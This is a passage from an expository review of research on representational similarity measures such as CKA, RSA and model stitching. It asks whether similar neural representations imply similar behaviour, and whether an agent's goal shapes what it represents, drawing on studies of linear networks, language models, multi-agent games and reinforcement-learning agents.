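Almudévar and Ortega nevertheless prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Their definitions resolve the apparent contradiction.

They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X representationally similar when each contains exactly the same information about X:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

In words, someone who knows either representation learns nothing more about the input X from the other. Functional similarity for a task Y is the same condition with Y in place of X. Two representations that meet the condition for X are functionally similar for every task whose right answer depends only on the input, Y = f(X). If Z₂ adds nothing about X to what Z₁ already reveals, it can't add anything about a function of X, and the same holds with Z₁ and Z₂ exchanged.

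This definition of functional similarity doesn't include any actual readout. Almudévar and Ortega note that two arbitrary readouts need not give the same predictions, and that only perfect readouts, which extract all the available information, would give equivalent ones. Their theorem is about what an agent's representation makes possible, while the determinism argument is about what the agent does, so the theorem applies to A, B and C without contradiction. If the task is to do what A does, C's vectors contain everything needed for it. A readout with weights −1 and −2 would give C the same scores as A, which are −1, 1 and −2, but C's actual readout has other weights. B would also act like A if it had A's readout.

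Almudévar and Ortega also allowed for a fitted map in their experiments, which compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, they trained a stitching layer, a simple map that converts one network's activations into input for the other network's later layers, and measured how much of the second network's accuracy remained. As the representational score approached 1, so did the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low representational scores also kept that much, so a representational match is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. All the networks were trained with supervision, and none was a transformer. The theorem assumes an exact match, so it guarantees nothing for a pair that scores 0.95.

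Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, show how much the fitted map can contribute. They took pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights, and fed the activations of one into the later layers of the other. With no map in between, the average cross-entropy, a measure of error, was 4.69 for one design and 6.99 for another, both worse than the 2.30 that a uniform guess over the ten classes would have scored. Like agent C, these combinations had a readout that did not fit the vectors it received. Adding a single trained stitching layer restored most of the lost performance. In the first design, accuracy came close to the original at most layers and was 80% of the original in the worst case. The first network's activations therefore contained the information, but in a form that the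 second network's later layers could not use without the map.

CKA can also be interpreted as a comparison of fitted readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from a target, a list with one number per situation. They fit a linear readout of that target from each network, with a penalty on large weights, and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. The average of this inner product over random targets, once normalised, is exactly linear CKA. A score of 1 means that readouts fitted this way would give matching predictions for any target, up to overall scale. The calculation does not use the networks' own readouts.

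Any measure that depends only on the two representations has this limitation. It must give A and B the same score as A and a copy of A, because its inputs are identical in both cases. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) uses this reasoning to prove a related result about learning. Two tasks can share identical representations even when training on them would change the readout's weights in orthogonal directions, and CKA and RSA can't distinguish such a pair from a task compared with itself.

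Sweeney also produced the effect in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. He kept the prompts fixed, so the activations were the same, and varied only the word that counted as the correct answer. He then tried to predict which task's training data would help most with another task. Choosing by similarity of activations found the best source 20% of the time, which is chance, while choosing by a measure that also took the model's errors into account found it 66.7% of the time. CKA failed where the tasks differed only in what the model had to do with its activations. It was often competitive on tasks where the activations do vary, and Sweeney doesn't conclude that it is useless.

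## What similarity scores say about behaviour

A high CKA between two robots would still be a good reason to expect them to act alike if, in networks that learn, similar geometry usually goes with similar behaviour. This might be true, but the theory gives it little support, and the experiments support it mainly for coarse differences, such as the one between trained and untrained models.

### One function, many representations

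Braun and colleagues analysed about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of input weights, W₁, to get the hidden representation h. It then multiplies h by a matrix of readout weights, W₂, to get the output:

h = W₁x, output = W₂h = W₂W₁x.

Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

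but the hidden representation is now Qh instead of h. Each entry of the RSM, here an inner product, changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. If Q is a rotation or a reflection, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and the RSM stays as it was. Other choices of Q can change it a great deal. Agent D came from agent A in this way, through a Q that multiplied the hazard by ten.

The representation can also stay the same while the function changes, as with agents A and B. If W₁ is invertible, a researcher can make this network compute any linear function F of the input by leaving W₁ unchanged and setting W₂ = FW₁⁻¹.

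The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. Suppose the robot's network also receives the colour of the path, which has no bearing on whether to stop. It could store hazard + colour, value, and 100 × colour, and give these three numbers the readout weights −2, 1 and 0.02. The score is then

−2 × (hazard + colour) + value + 0.02 × 100 × colour = value − 2 × hazard,

which is A's score. Colour dominates the RSM and has no effect on the action.

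Braun and colleagues derived a formula that covers every solution of this kind. To show how much the hidden representations can vary, they used a task in which a network assigns items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still assigned every item correctly, but its RSM did not reflect the hierarchy.

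### When the task fixes the geometry

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine its RSM, and task-agnostic if the RSM also depends on which of the many possible sets of input weights the network has. The elephant is task-agnostic. A network has a task-specific representation if it solves the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, or with the smallest possible sum of squared hidden activations and squared readout weights. Under either condition, the representation can vary only by rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the RSM.

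A network's performance, including on new data, depends only on the product W₂W₁. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so good performance doesn't force a network into one of these solutions. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't either, because noise ξ in the input adds W₂W₁ξ to the output, which also depends on the weights only through their product.

Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs the two layers separately. If random errors E₁ and E₂ get into the two matrices, the output becomes

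(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + E₂h + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x.

The error from noise in the readout weights, E₂h, grows with the hidden activations, and the error from noise in the first-layer weights, W₂E₁x, grows with the readout weights. In a network with one hidden neuron and weights w₁ = a and w₂ = 1/a, the output equals the input for any nonzero a. If the input has size 1 and the noise is equally strong in both weights, the expected squared error is proportional to a² + 1/a², apart from a constant. That sum is 2 for a = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10, although both networks compute the same function without noise.

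Braun and colleagues prove in general that, with suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected error is lowest exactly when the total of squared hidden activations and squared readout weights is lowest, a condition that makes the representation task-specific. They suggest that training methods which favour small weights may have a similar effect. This could be one reason real networks often resemble each other more than the algebra requires. But it is a bias in how networks learn, so a researcher who relies on it has to show that it applies to the networks being studied.

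In simulations, networks drifted at random through the sets of weights that solve a task, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores measured how similar pairs of them were. Whenever a pair included a task-agnostic network, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Pairs of task-specific networks had constant scores, but a network with the smallest weights did not perfectly match one with the smallest total of activations and readout weights, even when they computed the same function.

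Linear prediction of one network's activations from another's was no more reliable as a sign that the two computed the same function. R² was slightly higher on average when they did, but it depended more on the kind of solution the networks had learned. Activations in task-agnostic networks predicted those in other networks well, even when the networks computed different functions, because task-agnostic networks also stored inputs that their own task didn't need.

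Nonlinear networks can also make the same predictions with different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The only constraint was that the predicted digit had to stay the same for every training image. This constraint is loose because the probabilities behind those predictions could change, as could the predictions for new images.

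Some changes to a network preserve its outputs exactly, such as adding neurons that the readout ignores, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes were enough to make the representational similarity matrix (RSM) task-agnostic. As the linear theory predicts, networks with added or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy.

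In all these cases someone chose the weights on purpose, but training can also separate a network's geometry from its function. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* (Grant, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), networks that had learned the same task had similar or different representational similarity matrices (RSMs) depending on the size of their initial weights. Wide networks that had learned two different tasks had different RSMs if their initial weights were small, but similar RSMs if their initial weights were large.

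The second result arises because the networks received the same inputs. If a layer has very many neurons and its input weights stay close to their random starting values, W₁ᵀW₁ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the RSM of the hidden layer is roughly a scaled copy of the RSM of the inputs. Two such networks therefore get a high similarity score whatever they learned to do with the inputs.

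### Nearly the same outputs

If two agents behave in almost the same way, does it follow that their representations are similar? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for models that give an output y a probability proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the final-layer representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for that output. Many language models and image classifiers have this form.

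Exactly equal behaviour largely determines a model's representations. If two such models give every output the same probability on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final-layer representations into the other's. The representations are then said to be identifiable up to a linear map. The theorem requires that the representations and the output vectors span the whole space, so there must be more outputs than dimensions. A language model such as GPT-2 can easily meet this requirement, because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Braun and colleagues' networks can violate the spanning condition, because their hidden layers may contain directions that the readout ignores.

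Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result no longer holds when the models' behaviour differs slightly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a simulation, they kept the representations of two models fixed and made the output vectors longer. The KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a correlation score that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

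Longer output vectors make both models almost certain of the same top answer. The models rank the other answers differently, and those rankings reflect how each model arranges its representations, but the other answers then have so little probability that they hardly affect the KL divergence. For example, two robots may both stop on ice 99.9% of the time, and an observer who sees only the stopping can't tell that one would otherwise have slowed down and the other would have turned back.

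Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. One classifier represented trucks between cars and ships, and the other represented them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation score was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the two classifiers did not give nearly the same outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than at the start of the simulation.

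Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely answers also count. They prove that if this distance is small enough, the models' representations must be similar. The image classifiers they trained were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

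### The same geometry from different features

A high score can also result from the choice of test images. Suppose one system represents only how shiny objects are and another represents only their shape. On pictures of balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will place balloons close to light bulbs and far from dogs. Their representational similarity matrices will match, although the systems represent different properties. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and calls the result a mimic effect.

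In one experiment with trained networks, a pixel was added to each photograph in a set of ten classes, at a position that gave away the class. Networks that learned from the marked photographs classified them perfectly but did no better than chance without the pixel. A network that learned from the original photographs ignored the pixel, so the two kinds of network relied on different features.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On marked photographs, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the pixel network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When the positions were unrelated to those distances, the score was much lower, although the pixel networks relied on the pixel just as much.

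A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image reached the same RSA score with the monkeys' recordings as a network trained on natural photographs. RSA could also give a high similarity score to reinforcement learning agents that rely on different features.

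Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories also produce coincidences like those created by the carefully placed pixels. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships and aeroplanes in all three. Two systems can therefore arrange these categories in the same way while responding to different properties.

Testing on other images can reveal the difference. When the pixel was gone, the pixel networks' RSA score and accuracy both dropped. If one delivery robot detects ice and the other detects grey winter light, their geometries may match on pictures taken in January, but they would differ on pictures of ice in sunshine and dry paving under a grey sky.

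### Language models that give different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined whether models that disagree have different representations. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before it began to answer. The main comparisons use all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

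| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Middle layers, problems on which the pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Middle layers, problems on which the pair gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Layers before the "decision" stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
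| The same models with random, untrained weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that language models process their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. They compare this to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species but whose later processing differs. If they are right, two models can represent a problem similarly and still answer it differently because of differences in their later layers. The numbers are compatible with this, but several are weaker evidence than they appear.

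The biggest problem is that the untrained models, which have learned nothing about science or arithmetic, resemble one another more than the trained models do. (The average for trained models is lower here than elsewhere in the table, presumably because it covers different layers.) Usama and Chang accept that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design. So a CKA of 0.9 between two language models is not by itself evidence that they represent the same facts about a problem.

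The higher score for different answers may also have little to do with the disagreement. When both models are right, they give the same answer, so the same-answer group contains every problem that both solved. Usama and Chang found that CKA was lowest on those problems, at 0.897, compared with 0.935 where only one model was right and 0.959 where both were wrong. The score could therefore be higher for different answers because those problems include more failures.

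The number of problems in each group matters too. CKA is inflated when there are few inputs and many dimensions, as Usama and Chang acknowledge. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d independent dimensions each, CKA on n inputs is roughly

d / (d + n).

With 3,000 dimensions, this gives 0.79 for 800 inputs and 0.97 for 100, although the two sets being compared have nothing in common. The activations of real models vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation will be smaller, but it will still raise the smaller group's score more. Usama and Chang say only that the sizes of the same-answer and different-answer groups vary between pairs. A difference in size between the groups could account for part of the 0.045 gap between their scores.

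The comparison by difficulty does not have this weakness, because the two groups are of similar size (201 hard problems and 224 easy ones). The result also holds for the two largest models and under two other similarity measures. But although the gap is large in science and truthfulness, it is almost zero in common sense and reverses in mathematics, where CKA is 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

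The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 appears in nearly all pairs and could be the best evidence that models diverge after a shared stage, but the boundary between the stages depends on a probe. In each model, the later stage starts at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct, which may not be the layer where the model settles on an answer. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the boundary.

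A related experiment tested whether models share information about their own correctness. In 66% of cases, a probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model would be right. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct in 62.9% of cases, so the gain is about three percentage points. Usama and Chang also do not describe how they matched the two models' coordinates, so it is unclear what the probe measures in the second model.

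They then removed the probe's directions from the activations. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set. They take this to mean that the models share the information without using it, but the probe had found little to begin with, so removing what it found was unlikely to change much.

The remaining result is modest but relevant to the two robots. Pairs of models that disagreed about a problem did not have lower CKA in the middle layers than pairs that agreed, so a high score there is no reason to expect two models to give the same answer.

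### Which measures track behaviour

Similarity scores may be better at ranking many pairs of models than at predicting how one pair will behave. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested how well representational scores correlate with similarity in behaviour, using 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. For every pair of models, they computed several representational scores and several measures of how alike the models' classifications were, including whether the models made the same mistakes.

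Procrustes distance correlated most strongly with behaviour, at 0.70. It rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Linear CKA reached 0.66 and RSA 0.53. Linear prediction reached only 0.30, and canonical correlation analysis, which ignores every invertible linear change, reached 0.22. So the scores that are sensitive to stretching correlated more strongly with behaviour than those that ignore it or can compensate for it.

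Including untrained models in the study probably raised these correlations, because their classifications differ greatly from those of trained models. Procrustes distance clearly separated trained from untrained models, while linear prediction hardly did, so part of Procrustes distance's lead over linear prediction may come from this easy distinction. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully examine finer differences, such as those between networks with different starting weights.

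The "behaviour" also came from new linear readouts that Bo and colleagues trained on each model's activations. Behaviour measured this way can't reflect differences between the models' own readouts, which is where agents A and B differ. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA amounts to an average comparison of fitted linear readouts, so its agreement with this kind of behaviour is not surprising.

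A stitching test is closer to the models' own behaviour because it uses the second model's actual readout. Almudévar and Ortega point out that it must succeed in both directions. Any layer of a network passes the test in the forward direction with the next layer, because the network's own computation provides the map. The reverse map usually fails if the later layer has discarded information. Success in one direction therefore shows only that the first representation contains what the second readout needs.

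### Similarity and cooperation

Representational similarity may also predict how agents behave towards each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 language models play four games in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. They measured each pair's CKA on ordinary text and averaged it over all combinations of layers.

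In the first game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other had to guess the secret word. In the public goods game, both models could pay into a shared pot, which grew by 30% and was then split equally. In divide-a-dollar, each model demanded a share of a dollar, and neither got anything if the demands totalled more than a dollar. In the last game, the Keynesian beauty contest, each model tried to name a number close to two thirds of the average of their two numbers.

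Pairs of models with more similar representations did better on all four measures. The fitted increase from a CKA of 0 to 1 was 88% for correct guesses, 35% for earnings in the public goods game and 30% in divide-a-dollar, but only 4.5% for the score in the beauty contest. The statistical model allowed for some models doing better with every partner. The association also remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in general ability, and for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size.

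To test whether similar models get good outcomes simply because they make similar choices, Potter and colleagues added the gap between the two models' numerical choices to the analysis of the last three games. CKA still predicted earnings in the public goods game and in divide-a-dollar, and the gap did not. In the beauty contest, only the gap predicted earnings.

This is limited evidence, because the gap is a poor measure of cooperation in the two games where including it in the analysis made no difference. Two models that both pay in everything have a gap of zero, as do two that pay in nothing, but the first pair earns much more. In divide-a-dollar, the gap is also zero whether both models demand 50 cents or both demand 90 cents, but they get money only in the first case. In the beauty contest, a large gap directly lowers the players' combined score, and the effect of CKA was no longer statistically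 significant once the analysis included the gap. So representational similarity predicts something about cooperation beyond the size of the gap, but it may do so through other similarities in behaviour, such as a shared tendency to contribute.

The association was strongest for CKA in the first third of the layers. Potter and colleagues suggest that similar models cooperate better because they share a basic grasp of words and their meanings. They did not test this by altering any model's representations, and they could not directly measure how much the models' training data overlapped. Learning from the same texts could give models both similar early layers and similar habits in games, without the layers causing the habits.

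## Whether an agent's goal changes what it represents

Most of the networks compared so far had learned the same task or had similar training. The representations of agents with different goals might differ more, because different facts about the same situation are useful to them.

### The limited-capacity argument

A situation usually contains more detail than an agent can store and process. If agents keep the details that help them reach their goals, and different details help with different goals, agents with different goals will represent the same situation differently.

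Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, state this idea precisely for human planning. They call a simplified version of a problem a construal. It includes only some of the problem's causes and effects, such as the fact that a couch blocks anyone who walks into it. A person plans as if nothing else existed and then carries out the plan in the real world. The value of a construal c is

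VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in reality, and C(c) is the number of causes and effects that the construal includes.

Suppose two delivery robots start in the same courtyard, one heading for the north gate and the other for the south gate. Ice covers part of the way north, and a low bench stands on the way south. A robot scores 10 for a smooth trip or 5 for a trip with an accident, minus 1 for each obstacle it represents. The robot heading north scores 10 − 1 = 9 if it represents only the ice, 10 − 2 = 8 if it represents both obstacles, and 5 if it represents neither. The robot heading south scores highest if it represents only the bench.

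This result depends on the formula's penalty for representing an obstacle. Without that penalty, representing both obstacles is as good as representing one, and the formula gives no reason to expect the robots' representations to differ. A large network with an easy task may be close to this case. Braun and colleagues' networks could store information that their task didn't need without performing any worse.

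The goals must also require different facts. Agents A and B from the earlier examples weigh a hazard differently, but both need to know the hazard and the value. By this argument, their representations will differ only if they compress further, as agent E did when it kept its final score and discarded the two numbers used to compute it.

An agent with a single goal can sometimes act well while representing many situations identically. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes a grid of three rows and three columns in which an agent gets a reward for reaching the rightmost column. Always moving right is the best policy, so the agent could represent all nine cells identically and still follow it. To predict when the reward will come, however, it must distinguish the three columns. If the goal then moves to the middle column, an agent that already distinguishes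 the columns has the information it needs to reach it, unlike one that merged all the cells.

### People planning a route

Ho and colleagues tested their theory on people who steered a dot through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include in their plans.

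An obstacle on someone's route is easy to notice for other reasons, so a further set of mazes had obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. Participants later had to say which of two places had contained an obstacle, and the theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. As the theory predicted, people uncovered the relevant obstacles more often and looked at them for longer.

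Two control groups did no planning. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. After Ho and colleagues accounted for what these two groups remembered, the theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered. So neither seeing the maze nor moving through it fully explains the effect.

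People may be able to work out which obstacles to ignore without first representing them all. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which a person starts simulating with very little, looks where the simulation leads, and adds an object when it becomes relevant. The model makes useful predictions although it encodes only a small share of the objects.

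The experiments by Ho and colleagues support the claim that people represent what their plan requires, but are less direct evidence about goals. The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed from one maze to the next, so the experiments did not compare people with different goals in the same maze. They also measured awareness, memory and looking, and someone who can't recall an obstacle may still have registered it briefly.

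People with the same goal can also represent a situation differently. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that an obstacle's position affects whether people become aware of it, and that this effect of spatial attention varies considerably between individuals. So if two people represent a maze differently, that is not enough to show that they had different goals.

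### Two learning methods in one maze

Researchers can control an artificial agent's goal and network exactly. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They kept the goal and the network the same and varied the learning method.

One network learned with DQN (deep Q-network), a value-based method. It learns to predict the total future reward that follows each action, with later rewards counting for less, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The other learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which directly adjusts the probability of each action. PPO also learns to predict rewards, but mainly to guide those adjustments.

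Halvagal and colleagues use a grid of four cells to explain two ways of grouping positions. The agent gets a reward for reaching the top right cell.

| Cell | Steps to the goal | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 2 | up or right |
| Bottom right | 1 | up |
| Top left | 1 | right |
| Top right (goal) | 0 | none needed |

The first way groups cells with equivalent structure. If we reflect the grid across the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the bottom-right and top-left cells change places. If we also exchange "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", every move has the same result as before. In symbols, a pair of changes g, one for cells and one for actions, leaves the problem the same if

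P(s, a, s′) = P(gs, ga, gs′) and r(s, a) = r(gs, ga),

where P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r is the reward. Bottom right and top left are therefore equivalent. The agent is one step from the goal in both, although it has to move in different directions.

The second way groups cells where the agent takes the same action. This separates the bottom right from the top left, because the agent moves up from the first and right from the second. An agent that moves up from the bottom left would group that cell with the bottom right, although the bottom left is two steps from the goal and the bottom right is one.

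The main experiment used a larger maze in which reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. Both networks received an overhead image of the maze, had the same design up to the readout, and learned to solve the maze. Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each network's activations for every position and compared them by cosine similarity, as in RSA. In the DQN network, structurally equivalent positions had similar representations, while positions with the same best action did not. In the PPO network, the pattern was reversed.

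The pattern in the PPO network can't be a by-product of grouping by structure, because the two groupings overlap too little. Only 2.4% of all pairs of positions were structurally equivalent, while 30% shared a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network that groups by structure will also group by action to some extent. But only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were equivalent.

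DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from. DQN reuses stored experience, while PPO learns from fresh attempts by the current policy. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with deep SARSA, which predicts future reward like DQN but learns from fresh attempts like PPO. They used a smaller maze and retrained the DQN and PPO networks on it. The SARSA network grouped positions by structure, as DQN did, and showed only weak grouping by action.

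This is good evidence that the learning objective caused most of the difference. However, to help SARSA learn in this control, Halvagal and colleagues added a reward based on distance to the goal. Structurally equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so the extra reward may itself have encouraged the grouping they found.

The pattern was less clear in other tasks. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the DQN and PPO networks both grouped situations by action, but only DQN also grouped mirror images together. In the video game Pong, DQN grouped mirror images only slightly, and PPO grouped situations by action only near the end of the network.

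These networks behaved similarly but had different representations, so a difference between two agents' representations may come from how they learned rather than what they learned to achieve. The question about the two robots is the converse, and the experiment does not show that agents that act differently can share a representation. It also does not show that different goals produce different representations.

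It also does not show that either network had lost information about the agent's position, because a readout may still be able to separate two positions with similar representations. The DQN network predicted future reward more accurately than the PPO network, which is some evidence that they differed in usable information.

### World models recovered from action values

Two agents could also group situations differently and still know the same things about how their environment works. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. Their method, P-learning, works backwards from agents' predictions of reward to recover a world model, a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

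When actions have certain results, an agent's predicted reward for action a in state s with goal g should satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q_g(s, a) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′).

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, r_g(s′) is the reward for arriving there, V_g(s′) is the future reward expected from there, and γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. Ordinary value learning adjusts Q to fit the observed s′, whereas P-learning keeps Q fixed and searches for the s′ that makes the two sides of the equation equal.

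One goal may not be enough to identify s′. Take the four-cell grid again, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The right-hand side of the equation then has these values:

| Next cell | Goal at top right | Goal at top left |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Top left | 0.9 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose an agent in the bottom-left cell predicts 0.9 for "up" with the first goal. Given that value, the action could lead to either the bottom-right or the top-left cell, which are structurally equivalent. If the agent also predicts 1 for "up" with the second goal, only the top-left cell fits both values.

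Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment where each action has only one possible result in a given state, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The symmetric reward in the grid is an exception. When actions have random results, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

In practice, a few goals can be enough to recover a world model even in continuous environments, where the guarantees usually require infinitely many. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The agents' predicted rewards were far from the true ones, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered world model had an error of only 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside this model was close to the best possible at reaching a target joint velocity, although the original goals concerned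 only position.

The comparison most relevant to different goals used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. One agent learned to reach four positions, and another learned to reach four velocities. The world models recovered from the two agents differed from each other by only 0.00017 on the same error measure, but from the real environment by 0.0072, about 42 times as much.

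The two agents' predictions therefore imply almost the same account of how the car moves. In that sense they share knowledge despite their different goals, contrary to what the capacity argument might suggest. But both goals in this experiment required knowing nearly the same facts. The car's next position depends on its velocity, and its next velocity depends on the slope at its current position, so neither agent could have predicted its rewards well while ignoring position or velocity. Letcher and colleagues suggest more generally that agents like these tend to encode all the variables that depend on one another, even if the rewards depend directly on only some of them.

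The close agreement also calls for some caution because the two recovered models share most of their error. Both agents may have learned the same mistake, or the recovery method may have introduced it. When the predicted rewards don't fully determine the world model, P-learning fills in the rest partly from its starting guess, which could make the recovered models more alike than the agents' own models.

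In MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues calculated the world models from predicted rewards, policies and the known reward functions. They did not compare the agents' activations, so the result doesn't show that the two networks had similar geometry at any layer. It also doesn't show that either agent could use the recovered model to plan for a new goal.

### Exchanging parts between driving agents

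Stitching experiments do compare activations. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) stitched together parts of agents that drive a car round a track seen from above. They divided each network into an encoder (the convolutional layers that process the image) and a controller (everything after them).

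The agents Ricciardi and colleagues studied had different tasks. Some drove normally, some drove a slower car, and some had the same driving commands in a different order. The researchers used matching images of the track to fit a linear map plus a constant shift from one encoder's activations to another's. They didn't train the combined agents any further.

With a fitted linear map between them, encoders from agents trained on red grass worked well with controllers trained on green grass for other tasks. The average score was 824 with slow-driving controllers and 838 with controllers for the reordered commands, compared with 83 and 138 without the map. For comparison, red-grass encoders scored 807 with red-grass controllers for normal driving, also with a map. So the encoders' outputs contained the information that controllers for different tasks needed, in a form that a linear map could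 convert.

An earlier method from the same group requires a closer match between encoders. In *R3L* (2024), the controller receives only the similarities between the current image's representation and those of a set of reference images, so the two encoders must share much of their geometry. With red-grass encoders, this method scored 790 for the reordered commands but only 476 for slow driving. Training for a lower speed may therefore change the encoder's geometry while leaving the information recoverable. This evidence is weak, because the slow-driving scores had a standard deviation of 430.

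The encoder is also an early part of the network. Its few convolutional layers may preserve most of an image whatever the agent's task, so differences between goals could appear only in the controller. Even small errors in the map can affect performance. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, the combined agents did much worse than agents trained as a whole.

### The same place with different controls

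A single network may also need different actions to reach the same goal. In *Learning to Abstract Visuomotor Mappings using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Velazquez-Vargas, Christian and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory from step to step, to move a cursor across a grid using three keys. The keys had two possible arrangements, so the same move could require a different key. Only one of the two networks received a cue that identified the arrangement.

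Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues averaged each network's memory activations at every grid location and correlated the averages for the two arrangements. Without the cue, the averages stayed highly correlated. With the cue, the correlation started lower and fell to about zero by the sixth step. The network with the cue also performed better.

As with a network under two instructions, information about the key arrangement can lower the correlation even if the network with the cue encodes each location in the same way under both arrangements. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that the network represented each location in two unrelated ways.

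### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies only the reward and then compares the networks' representations using RSA. A brief literature search found no study that does, although one may exist.

The agents for such a study are not hard to produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in the same kind of maze, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then recorded which of two objects each agent went to first. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. But an agent that learned to reach red crosses and now goes to a black cross instead of a red ring may still represent colour well and give it little weight. Comparing activations might show whether the agent represents colour, which its choices alone can't.

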